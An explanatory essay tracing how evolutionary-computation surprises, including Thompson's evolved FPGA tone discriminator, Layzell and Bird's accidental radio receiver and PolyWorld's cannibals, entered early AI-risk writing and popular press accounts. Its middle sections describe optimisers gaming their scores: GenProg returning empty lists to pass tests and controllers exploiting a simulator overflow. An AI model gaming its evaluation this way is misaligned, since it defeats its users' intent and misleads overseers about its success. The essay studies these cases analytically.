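# How surprising results from evolutionary computation entered early writing on AI risk

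## What is evolutionary computation, and when is its result a surprise?

Evolutionary computation is a family of computer search methods modelled on Darwinian evolution. A program holds a population of candidate solutions, repeatedly varies them, and keeps those that score best. Engineers use it for problems that are hard to solve by direct calculation, such as shaping an antenna or controlling a robot. In the 1990s and early 2000s, some of them used it to design electronic circuits and got working designs that nobody had expected.

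Outside engineering, two of the founding writers on AI risk used those results in their early work. AI risk is the danger that AI systems much more capable than people would do vast and perhaps irreversible harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013). Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. The relevant texts date from about 2000 to 2014, when Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide public. How much we can learn about AI from an evolved circuit depends on how the search that produced it works.

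### The loop, with numbers

Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948, and three groups turned the idea into working methods during the 1960s, as Eiben and Smith recount in *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2012). Lawrence Fogel called his version evolutionary programming, John Holland called his a genetic algorithm, and Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel called theirs evolution strategies. Since the early 1990s researchers have treated all of these, along with John Koza's later genetic programming, as variants of one technique. In the technical literature, "evolutionary programming" refers to Fogel's variant, which never combines two parents and searches only by mutation. Yudkowsky usually uses the term more broadly, for any production of software by evolutionary computation.

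To set up a search, the user chooses a way of encoding candidates as data, often as strings of 0s and 1s. The user also supplies a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate and so determines which ones leave offspring. Eiben and Smith say it defines what "improvement" means. The remaining steps are largely the same from one problem to another. The program makes a first population at random and scores it. It then repeatedly picks parents with a bias towards high scores, recombines pairs of them, mutates the offspring in places and scores the results, until some candidate is good enough. That may never happen, so the user also sets a limit, such as a maximum computing time or a number of generations without improvement. *What is an Evolutionary Algorithm?*, a textbook chapter from 2003, lists the usual choices.

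TJHSST's *A Genetic Algorithm By Hand*, a teaching page from a high school in Virginia, works through one turn of the loop with an example from David Goldberg's textbook on genetic algorithms. The task is to find the largest value of x² for whole numbers x from 0 to 31. Each candidate is a string of five bits that represents x in binary, and its score is x². Coin tosses determined the four starting strings.

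Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string gets a slice in proportion to its score. The string 11000 (the number 24, with a score of 576) gets 49% of the wheel, while 01000 (the number 8, with a score of 64) gets about 5%. In the example, four spins land on 11000 twice, 01101 and 10011 once each, and 01000 not at all. The program then pairs the chosen strings at random, cuts each pair at a random point and swaps the tails. Cutting 01101 and 11000 after the fourth bit gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting 11000 and 10011 after the second bit gives 11011 and 10000. Mutation then flips each bit with a probability of one in a thousand, so all twenty bits will usually stay unchanged.

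Suppose that in a second round the wheel picks 11011 twice, 11001 once, and 01100, the weakest string in the population, once. Cutting 11011 and 01100 after the second bit and swapping their tails gives 11100 and 01011. The other pair, 11011 and 11001, differ in a single bit, so swapping their tails gives the same two strings back.

| Starting strings | Score | After one round | Score | After two rounds | Score |
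|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 (13) | 169 | 01100 (12) | 144 | 11100 (28) | 784 |
| 11000 (24) | 576 | 11001 (25) | 625 | 01011 (11) | 121 |
| 01000 (8) | 64 | 11011 (27) | 729 | 11011 (27) | 729 |
| 10011 (19) | 361 | 10000 (16) | 256 | 11001 (25) | 625 |
| Total | 1,170 | Total | 1,754 | Total | 2,259 |

The weak string had only about three chances in ten of being picked in four spins, but it was the only string left with a 1 in the third place. Without it, recombination could not have produced anything above 27, and the search would have had to wait for a mutation. Now the next round need only cut 11100 and 11011 after the third bit to produce 11111, which is 31, the right answer. This is why most versions of the method give poor candidates a small chance of reproducing.

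### The same search with a slightly different score

Suppose the user wants the largest number and chose the square only as a convenient stand-in for size. The fitness function has two parts, a rule for decoding the string and a formula for scoring the resulting number. Suppose also that the decoding rule changes so that the leftmost bit counts for −16 instead of +16, which is how computers ordinarily store negative numbers. The strings now stand for the numbers from −16 to 15, but the user still scores them by the square because that worked before.

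Scoring each number by its square no longer finds the largest one. The largest number is now 15, or 01111, which scores 225. The string 10000 stands for −16, the smallest number available, but it scores 256, which makes it the best candidate by the program's only standard. The old winner, 11111, now stands for −1 and scores 1. In the starting population, 13 and −13 tie at 169, so selection can't distinguish them. A run might still stall at 01111, since that string differs from 10000 in every bit. The user would then get the right answer only because the search had failed to find the highest score.

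The program did not malfunction. The loop is a blind search, with only a score to guide it and no foresight or model of what its user wants. *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* (Eiben and Smith, 2015) lists blindness to human preconceptions as one of the method's attractions, because it leads to effective designs that an expert's habits would rule out. The same blindness also allows the search to return −16, which those habits would rule out too.

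### Natural selection, artificial selection and evolutionary computation

Early texts on AI risk move between computer experiments, animal breeding and the evolution of life on Earth. This is understandable, since all three involve heredity, variation and selection. But they differ in whether anyone has a goal for the process, and in how much of it that person controls.

In natural selection, nobody sets a goal. Some organisms leave more offspring than others, and an observer afterwards calls them fitter. In an evolutionary algorithm, the user chooses the fitness function in advance, and reproduction then depends on the score. Eiben and Smith's review begins its comparison of the two processes with this difference.

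In artificial selection, or breeding, a person with a purpose chooses which horses or maize plants reproduce. People have done this for roughly twice as long as they have used wheels, but for nearly all of that time they controlled only the choice of parents and did not understand how traits passed to offspring. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) therefore describes breeding as artificial selection with natural reproduction. In evolutionary computation, the experimenter designs every component, including some that biology lacks, such as recombination among more than two parents.

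Unlike a programmer who relies on a fitness function, a breeder can judge the whole animal and reject a fast horse for its vicious temper, even without having listed temper as a criterion beforehand. A fitness function contains only what somebody thought to write into it, and whatever it leaves out has no effect on which candidates reproduce. This difference has exceptions. In some computer systems a person picks the parents by eye, and biologists who breed proteins in the laboratory often select by a measured criterion. Those biologists have a saying that applies equally to programmers, "you get what you select for", which *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes as the first rule of their field.

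Some populations that evolve inside a computer also have no fitness function. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990, self-copying programs competed for processor time with no target, and parasites appeared that used their neighbours' copying code. This surprised Ray, but he had set no goal that the programs could have met literally while missing what he intended. Examples from natural history may likewise show that evolution is inventive or hard to predict, but they involve no user whose intention it could have defeated.

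### Three claims, and a test for each

Lehman and colleagues define a surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from the experimenter's expectations, so whether a result is a surprise depends partly on the experimenter. Their paper collects 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so it can show what kinds of surprises happen but not how often. It appeared too late for Yudkowsky or Bostrom to have drawn on it in the period up to 2014, but it offers a good stock of cases to sort. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight, since once someone has explained −16, everybody thinks they would have predicted it.

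A surprising result can support any of three claims, but an example that is good evidence for one may not support the others.

Unpredictability is the claim that people cannot foresee which solution a search will find. The test is whether the experimenter foresaw how the goal would be reached, since the goal itself is usually what they asked for. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, for instance, evolved the connections between two light sensors and two wheels in a small robot that was supposed to drive towards a lamp. In a well-known wiring for this task, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, and they wondered whether evolution would find it. Many of their robots instead reached the lamp by backing into it or by spinning towards it in lopsided circles.

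A general reason to expect such surprises is that, for many programs, no method of working out the result is quicker than running them. A user can check all 32 five-bit strings by hand, but not the roughly 10³⁰ strings of a hundred bits. Still, a single surprise shows only that certain people did not foresee a result, not that nobody could have.

Literal-mindedness is the claim that a search meets the stated criterion and ignores the unstated intention. A result is an example if it defeated the user's purpose. The number −16 is one example. Another came from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software and scores each repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has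 nothing out of order.

The loophole may also be in the simulator. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and got nearly perfect scores suspiciously early. The evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. Bostrom later used the term "perverse instantiation" for satisfying a goal as stated while defeating its purpose. Watson and Ficici's spinning robots looked odd, but they are not evidence of a goal being taken too literally, because their builders wanted robots that reached the light and got them.

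The power of search is the claim that search finds good solutions that human designers would miss. The test is whether the result is better for the user than a human design. One evolved system of lenses scored twice as well as solutions that an earlier paper had called probably optimal, but it contained a lens more than 20 metres thick.

A result also doesn't count as a surprise here just because evolution did better than the experimenter expected. Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients whose end they had no way to sense, and assumed that even the best would overshoot by a step. One organism evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end. Nobody foresaw that, but a competent programmer could have written the counter fairly easily.

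The spinning robots are a stronger case, because they coped better than the standard wiring with high speeds, with differences between one robot's hardware and another's, and with corners. Another is the evolved antenna that NASA flew on its ST5 spacecraft. The search that produced it tried many unusual shapes that Eiben and Smith think expert designers would have been unlikely to produce. Since 2004 the field has also held an annual competition, the Humies, for "human-competitive" results, though a result can compete with human designers without beating them. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) describes evolutionary algorithms as rivalling human designers in tasks from steering finless rockets to patching software bugs, but adds that the solutions tend to be limited in complexity. Eiben and Smith also write that in many cases a solver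 hand-crafted for the problem will do better than an evolutionary algorithm, although it might take years to build.

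## What happened in the evolved-circuit experiments?

Researchers in evolvable hardware evolve circuit designs, often testing each one on a real chip or board. Two of the field's best-known surprises come from the University of Sussex in England. In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that could tell two tones apart by means he couldn't fully explain. A few years later, Paul Layzell and Jon Bird found that some circuits evolved as oscillators were in fact radio receivers.

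The Sussex group was looking for strange circuits. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) note that human designers split a complicated system into modules, keep the interactions between them small, and often make every part wait for a shared clock, because the resulting circuit is easy to analyse. An evolutionary algorithm can do without these rules, since it selects circuits only by how well they perform. Thompson and colleagues warned that this freedom has drawbacks, because the search needs a great many trials, and a simulation detailed enough to replace them may be as slow as the real circuit, or impossible.

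One example was a robot that kept away from walls. Its controller consisted of 32 bits of memory and a few flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). It took in sonar echoes and drove two motors. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, adds that further runs failed when Thompson forced the controller to keep in step with a clock.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1997) reports Thompson's best-known experiment. The experiment used a field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, a chip that software can rewire by writing new bits into its memory. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 grid. Each cell exchanges signals with its four neighbours and computes a simple logical function of what it receives. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output in fixed places. Eighteen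 bits set up each cell, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit, and there are about 10⁵⁴² such strings. None of them could damage the chip, so the program could try any string without checking it first.

The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. Both were square waves, which alternate between a high and a low voltage. The output had to go to 5 volts for one tone and to 0 for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves, or with a resistor and a capacitor, which charge at a known rate. Thompson ruled out a clock and all parts outside the chip because he wanted to see what the silicon could do when nobody forced it to behave like a textbook circuit. That left him with cells that react in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts a tenth of a millisecond or a full millisecond, around 100,000 times as long. He says many people thought the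 task would be impossible.

The search was fairly ordinary. It began with fifty random strings. In each generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the top string averaged twice as many offspring as the middle one. It recombined parents 70% of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. To score a circuit, the program loaded it onto the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. That took five seconds per circuit, a little over four minutes per generation, and about two weeks for 5,000 generations, during which Thompson worked on another project.

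During each burst an integrator, a device that adds up voltage over time, measured the output. Thompson's 1996 preprint writes the reading at the end of burst *t* as i_t, the set of 1 kHz bursts as S₁ and the set of 10 kHz bursts as S₁₀. The score was then

fitness = 1/10 × | k₁ × (sum of i_t over S₁) − k₂ × (sum of i_t over S₁₀) |

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. In words, a circuit did well if its average output differed greatly between the two tones. The vertical bars make any difference positive, so it did not matter which tone got the high voltage.

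Thompson chose the odd-looking constants so that a circuit that merely copied its input to its output would score zero. A square wave is high for half of each cycle whatever its frequency, so such a circuit's average output should be the same for both tones, and its score should be zero even with both constants set to 1. But the integrator used to measure the output responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, by about 0.7% judging from the ratio of the constants, so these circuits earned a small score. Thompson found that the search then got stuck on them permanently, because they scored better than any circuit the search could easily reach from them. He measured the integrator's effect and set the constants to cancel it.

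Thompson had already had to abandon another scoring method, which checked only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a logical 0 from a logical 1. It gave no credit for small improvements, and those runs failed. The search was blind, but Thompson had learned a good deal from earlier failures when he wrote its score. He says that devising a suitable evaluation can be non-trivial.

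An oscilloscope on the output pin let him watch the best circuit of each generation.

| Generation | Output for the 1 kHz tone | Output for the 10 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Constant 5 V | Constant 5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple |
| 650 | High, with occasional drops | Copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 V | Not yet steady |
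| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Steady at 0 V | Steady at 5 V |

The best of the fifty random circuits did not respond to its input and scored slightly above zero because of noise. By generation 1,100 the response to the low tone was almost perfect, but by generation 1,400 the best circuit's response was messy, though it distinguished the two tones. By generation 2,800 the high and low outputs had swapped, which the scoring formula allowed. Rare spikes persisted until about generation 4,100. Nothing visibly changed in the last thousand generations, and Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

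Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output nearly always ends up at one of two extreme voltages, which engineers treat as 0 and 1. This works only if the designer follows certain rules, such as giving each gate time to settle before its inputs change again. Thompson's program did not enforce these rules, so the search could use anything the transistors did when connected in arbitrary ways, including producing voltages between the two extremes. It ended up using a digital chip as an analogue device.

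### The cells that were not connected

The finished circuit had many tangled feedback loops. Thompson first traced every path that could lead to the output and removed the cells that weren't on any of them, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. The program released the cell if performance suffered and otherwise left it fixed, then picked another. Some cells had so little influence individually that the automatic test missed it, so Thompson checked those himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes.

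In the end, 32 cells had to stay active. Some of them had no connected path to the output, so by the chip's wiring diagram they should have made no difference. Holding one of these constant in the top-left corner added unwanted pulses or a slight delay. Holding another constant in the bottom right severely degraded the circuit, although no neighbouring cell used its function's output. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but he had not established which.

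Thompson and Layzell later analysed the circuit in much more depth and found that the output changed only when the input wave dropped from high to low. While the wave was high, the whole circuit appeared completely still, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the drop the output settled at the right level for how long the wave had been high. Something in the chip must have kept track of time while the logic was idle. They could not reproduce the behaviour in simulation or with a copy of the circuit built from separate small chips. The unconnected cells lay on or beside paths where tiny delays mattered, so they probably fine-tuned the timing.

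The people who ran the experiment studied the circuit for years and understood most of it, but not its timer, which was essential to how it worked. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell could still say only that the timer was "possibly parasitic capacitance", the small amount of charge that wires and transistors store as an unintended side effect.

### Heat, and a move across the chip

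A circuit that depends on the fine physical detail of one piece of silicon may stop working when the silicon changes. Thompson tested this in two ways.

Thompson tested the effect of temperature by warming the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it by opening the laboratory windows. At about 31°C, the temperature at which he had evolved it, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 for any below 1.6 kHz. Both tones were well clear of these cutoffs, but heating or cooling the chip shifted the cutoffs. At 43°C the output for the high tone sometimes dropped to 0, and at 23.5°C the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10-degree range that the population had experienced during the run, and Thompson thought that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". Layzell compared it with commercial chips,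 which work over around 120 degrees, and called its range small by conventional standards.

For the other test, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The design that had been fittest in the original region lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, the search had restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved the new population back to the original corner, the design that had been fittest in the second region got worse, but a related design worked perfectly.

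These results are milder than some descriptions of them. Layzell wrote in 1998 that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, though he added that it needed relatively few generations to recover. The 1997 paper reports only a 7% loss in performance, and only for a move within one chip. An engineer who needs a steady output might call that a failure, but the circuit did not stop working. Performance also dropped when Thompson and Layzell later loaded the circuit onto a different chip of the same type. Xilinx has since stopped making that series of chips, which complicated later attempts to repeat the experiment.

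### The oscillator that was a radio

Layzell built his own test bed, the evolvable motherboard, partly because nobody could probe most points inside Thompson's chip. It is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches with sockets for up to six plug-in boards, which can carry transistors or any other parts the experimenter wants to try. A string of bits opens and closes the switches to wire the parts together in one of roughly 10⁴²⁰ ways. Experimenters can probe the points where the parts connect.

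Layzell used the board to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a steadily repeating signal. An engineer would normally set the signal's frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell allowed ten transistors and no capacitors, with a target frequency of 25 kHz.

The score had two parts. One was the strength of the output signal. The other increased as the signal's frequency approached 25 kHz. To favour steady signals, Layzell multiplied this second part by the ratio of the lowest to the highest frequency in 20 samples taken over two milliseconds. He counted it only for frequencies above 60 Hz, so that a circuit would not be rewarded for picking up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity.

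Layzell had foreseen that a circuit might output a stray signal instead of generating its own, and he had blocked the most obvious one. But he had to use a scoring rule that could still reward others. Ten transistors oscillate only when their voltages and currents are just right, and random circuits almost never meet that condition. His preliminary runs, which rewarded only genuine oscillation, confirmed this. He therefore gave credit for any strong output, even noise, so that the search would have something to build on.

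Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1% of the target frequency and with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. These were the first oscillators evolved on real hardware to reach their target. Some other circuits also scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals were stable enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a good score, and the scoring formula did not account for their source.

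Nobody had supplied the aerial that a radio receiver needs, but the copper tracks of the circuit board served as one. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the input extremely sensitive. Bird and Layzell confirmed this sensitivity by observing that, in many of the circuits that failed to oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near and fell again if that person was earthed. This is direct evidence for the aerial, but Bird and Layzell are a little more cautious about the radio signals, writing that "it seems" some circuits had amplified them.

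Two other cases in the paper involve laboratory equipment that was not meant to be part of the circuit. In earlier experiments by Layzell, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was plugged in, because it gave them a path to 0 volts through its internal resistance of 10 million ohms. The evidence for this is unusually good, since the circuit worked when Layzell simulated it with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

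In the other case, some of the evolved oscillators ran well until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, and then they stopped, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. They did not need the iron to run. When the experimenter reloaded the design onto the board, it worked whether the iron was on or off, but it failed if the board's switches closed in a different order than they had originally. Bird and Layzell's explanation is that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that arose only when the switches closed in the original order. A tiny disturbance in the power supply was then enough to knock the circuit out of its working state.

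Even the ten successful oscillators were hard to explain. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected to find did not oscillate. Layzell had built the board to make evolved circuits easier to analyse, but its switches almost certainly played a part in the oscillation, and a probe could reach only the ends of a switch, not its inside.

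### Cannibals in PolyWorld

Similar things can happen without any physical hardware. Larry Yaeger's 1994 paper *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* described a simulated world he had written at Apple Computer. Bostrom cites the paper alongside the circuits. PolyWorld is a flat plain where food grows and simple organisms live, each controlled by a small neural network. The organisms can eat, mate, fight, move and turn, all of which use energy. An organism that runs out of energy dies, and its body turns into food. Parents pass on their genes, with mutations, to their offspring.

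Yaeger used a fitness function only at the start. It rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy left. Once a population could maintain its numbers by breeding, survival was the only test. He hoped complex behaviour would emerge without anybody programming it.

One type of organism, which Yaeger called the "indolent cannibals", appeared again and again. They hardly moved from where they were born, and they mated with, fought, killed and ate their parents and offspring. They were most common in early versions of the program, in which parents did not have to give any of their own energy to a newborn. Each birth therefore added energy to the world, and Yaeger says the cannibals were exploiting "an essentially free energy source". After he corrected the energy accounting, they appeared only in occasional outbreaks near the corners of the world, where organisms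 that steered badly tended to collect.

The organisms appeared to be breeding their own food, so Yaeger tested this by changing the program so that dead organisms left no food. Cannibal colonies still emerged, and he concluded that the main advantage of staying put was the ready supply of mates. The two findings are consistent if the early program mainly made it easier to have offspring, with food as a secondary benefit.

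Other populations also evolved simple strategies. The "frenetic joggers" lived in a world without walls or edges, where an organism that left on one side reappeared on the other. They ran straight ahead at full speed, always ready to eat and mate, and bumped into enough food and partners to survive. The "edge runners" circled the border, where they easily met other runners and found dead ones to eat. In a version with deadly edges, "dervishes" survived by constantly turning. None of these strategies required vision, which Yaeger had spent a good deal of effort on. In later runs, some organisms slowed down to graze, fled from attackers or followed one another.

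Yaeger's evidence is mostly what he saw on the screen. He had not yet analysed the genes of these "species", and he describes the program's tools as better for building intuitions than for detailed measurement. The free energy was certainly a flaw in his program, and the organisms exploited it. But he had not required them to be industrious or to spare their children, so the cannibals, unlike the radio, were not a failed attempt at a task.

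### What the experimenters concluded

Thompson found the tone discriminator encouraging. To design such a circuit on paper, he argues, a person would need equations for the electrical interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Nobody can write those equations, so designers divide the circuit into parts and restrict how the parts affect one another. Evolution on a real chip doesn't need the equations because it tests each change on the chip itself. It can therefore reach designs that the usual methods exclude in advance. *Explorations in design space* (Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum, 1999) later presented this argument as the first two of its three hypotheses, that conventional design never considers most of the possible circuits and that evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, where there may be better ones.

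It is less clear whether the tone discriminator was itself better than a human design. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that it used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same problem, but conceded that such claims are "always open to attack from genius designers". He did not report testing it against a human-designed circuit. The comparison also holds only under his rule against clocks and outside parts, which a designer building a real product would have no reason to accept.

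Layzell uses the BC109, a common transistor, to show why designers include extra parts. Its typical amplification is 350, but individual specimens range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the exact figure for one specimen can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier fails altogether if the transistor is replaced with another BC109. Engineers therefore use a design that works with any specimen above a minimum amplification, which needs about four times as many additional components. An evolved circuit can save parts by relying on the properties of particular specimens, but like the two-resistor amplifier, it then fails with others.

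Thompson proposed making robustness part of the test by scoring each design on about ten chips at once, taken from different production batches and held at different temperatures, with some variation in the power supply. A design that worked only on one chip at 31°C would then score poorly. He did not promise success, since no set of tests can cover every combination of conditions. Layzell thought this was the only practical method available, but he worried because it would keep the search from using effects peculiar to one chip, and he thought there was still much to discover about what such effects could do.

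Bird and Layzell draw the general lesson that unconstrained evolution on real hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". These characteristics may lie anywhere in the circuit's surroundings, as well as in its components. They accept that the resulting circuits often work only in narrow conditions, and compare them to organisms closely adapted to a very stable environment. Adding constraints can make the circuits easier to understand, but it rules out some of the unusual designs.

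Bird and Layzell treated the radio as an example of how a device can acquire a new sense, as land animals did when bones that had once supported gills and jaws became part of the ear. They knew of only one earlier machine that had done anything comparable. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask passed a current through a dish of iron salts, so that metal threads grew between the electrodes. He rewarded useful behaviour with more current, and in about half a day he had trained the dish to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Nobody had designed the dish's ear or the radio's aerial. Bird and Layzell argue that acquiring a new sense this way is practically impossible in a simulation, because the programmer must decide beforehand what can affect what. The creatures in a simulated world like PolyWorld can exploit a mistake in how the program accounts for energy, but they can't detect radio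 waves unless somebody has programmed radio waves.

Two years later, Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) told the story to a wider public. The journalist wrote that the circuit had "cheated", while Layzell described his own reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor" and compared the circuit to a child who solves a common problem in an original way. Bird called the radio an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that shapes how people think about a problem.

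The same article quotes Jason Lohn, who led the group at NASA's Ames Research Center that evolved the ST5 antenna. He divided engineers into those who will accept any design that works and those who need to know what is inside it, and said that his field couldn't really help the second group. He had also seen evolved circuits adapt to their experimenters' mistakes. Sometimes a researcher discovered that a faulty wire had been powering the circuits, and many of the most promising designs stopped working when somebody repaired it.

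## How did writers on AI risk come to hear of these experiments?

Few people outside engineering read the proceedings of conferences on evolvable hardware. Most people who heard about Thompson's chip or the evolved radio did so through magazines, newspaper columns and websites, and the story changed as it spread. Bostrom cites the engineers' own papers in the endnotes of *Superintelligence*, though a popular account may have led him to them. There is less evidence about Yudkowsky. In 2001 a subscriber forwarded a newspaper column about Thompson to a mailing list that Yudkowsky wrote for, and a website that announced one of his papers in 2002 also covered the evolved radio. He could easily have learned of the circuits from either source, but neither fact shows that he did.

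### Thompson's chip in the press

On 15 November 1997, the British weekly New Scientist ran a long feature on Thompson, *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997). Davidson stressed how mysterious Thompson's circuit was and how few components it used. The standfirst includes the phrase "a lean, mean machine that nobody understands", and the article opens with a later version of the circuit, which Thompson had evolved to tell the spoken word "go" from "stop". Davidson wrote that this circuit used fewer than a tenth of the components a human designer would have needed. He left out Thompson's caveat that a genius designer might always prove such a claim wrong.

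Davidson also asked what would happen if evolved chips went into engines or medical equipment. Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, wondered who could guarantee a safety-critical part when "nobody knows how it works". Pierre Marchal, who led research on computer architectures at a Swiss institute, did not share this concern. He said that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either, and that if an evolved chip malfunctions, the engineer can add a constraint to the fitness test and evolve a better one. This assumes that somebody notices the fault in time. Marchal saw a "real possibility" that machines would evolve beyond human reasoning, but he thought humanity could destroy itself far more easily with a bomb than with "these alien technologies". Both Harvey's worry and Marchal's reply were in print more than two years before Yudkowsky's institute existed.

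In June 1998 the American magazine Discover published Gary Taubes's *Evolving A Conscious Machine*, which connected the experiments to machine consciousness. Harvey told Taubes that people deny that ordinary machines have minds partly because they can trace how the machines work. Nobody could trace how an evolved robot worked, he argued, so people would be readier to believe it was conscious if it acted that way. Thompson declined to speculate, saying that his work had no bearing on consciousness and that extrapolating to humans led into "philosophically dodgy areas". Taubes nevertheless suggested that the builders of a conscious machine might one day look back on Thompson's chip as the beginning.

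Four years before the radio made the news, Taubes also told a similar story. Some of Thompson's circuits had come to depend on the personal computer that ran the search, and one failed during a public demonstration when Thompson slightly changed the computer's program.

The details changed between accounts. Thompson had found that 32 cells mattered, including some with no connected path to the output. Davidson wrote that 32 were essential and that "a further five" had no such path, which seems to count the unconnected cells twice. The technology columnist Paul Gilster repeated the figure of five in an American newspaper column, *Computers that improve themselves*, in April 2001. *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a Damn Interesting web article that brought the story new readers, put the total at 37, which is Davidson's 32 plus five. This suggests that the article draws on Davidson's feature,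 directly or through others, rather than on Thompson's paper. The table compares these accounts.

| Account | Cells that mattered | Saving over a human design | Effect of moving the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson, 1997 | 32, some of them unconnected | Much less silicon, but open to challenge | Lost about 7% of its score elsewhere on the same chip |
| Davidson, 1997 | 32, and five unconnected | Under a tenth of the components | Unreliable elsewhere on the same chip |
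| Taubes, 1998 | 32, some of them unconnected | A human would need 10 to 100 times as many cells, or a clock | Would not work on another chip |
| Gilster, 2001 | About a third of the 100, and five unconnected | "A huge order of magnitude" | Not mentioned |
| Damn Interesting, 2007 | 37, five of them unconnected | "A fraction of the resources" | Did not work reliably on other chips |

Thompson had forbidden the use of a clock, which makes the job easy. Of the four popular accounts, only Taubes's mentions that a designer with a clock would not need the extra cells. Readers of the other three could reasonably conclude that blind search had beaten human engineers at their own job.

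*On the Origin of Circuits* is also the closest of these accounts to later arguments about AI risk. It mentions a fear that a dormant "gene" in a medical or flight-control system might suddenly express itself and send the software on "an unpredictable rampage". It also warns that "poorly defined criteria" might let a self-adapting system explore dangerous options in pursuit of efficiency. The article links the two fears with the word "similarly", though the first is about unpredictability and the second about literal-mindedness. It adds that these systems seem intelligent only because the public never sees the failed designs, which are the overwhelming majority. The article came out too late to have started anyone's thinking in 2000 or 2001. By 30 June 2007 a biology blog had picked it up in *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007), which used the same baffling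 chip to make a point about living things.

### Gilster's column on Extropians and Slashdot

Extropians was an email list for people who hoped to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Its subscribers argued at length about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people would make the future impossible to foresee. The economist Robin Hanson, the novelist Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky took part in one such debate in September 1998, recorded in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Bostrom also posted to the list in the 1990s.

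Gilster's column appeared in North Carolina's News & Observer on 9 April 2001. Somebody copied it to a list for odd science news the next day, and Eugene Leitl, a regular contributor to the Extropians list, forwarded it there on the 11th. Gilster wrote that Thompson's chip worked "preternaturally well" and that its maker could not say how. He asked whether anyone could rely on such a system in a nuclear power plant. He then described a reconfigurable computer that NASA was buying, which its makers had named HAL, like the machine that threatens its crew in *2001*.

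Three weeks later the chip came up in a thread called *Keeping AI at bay*. Leitl had written that evolved circuits were compact and not at all obvious, and that people could not analyse them well or improve them by hand. In his reply on 3 May, Damien Sullivan (2001) mentioned "the 'magical' evolved FPGA" as though everybody knew about it. He asked whether anyone had repeated the experiment under varying conditions to see if that produced a more normal design. He also imagined an evolved AI complaining to its creators that it was as badly built as they were, and could not even make backups because it depended on the physical quirks of its own chip.

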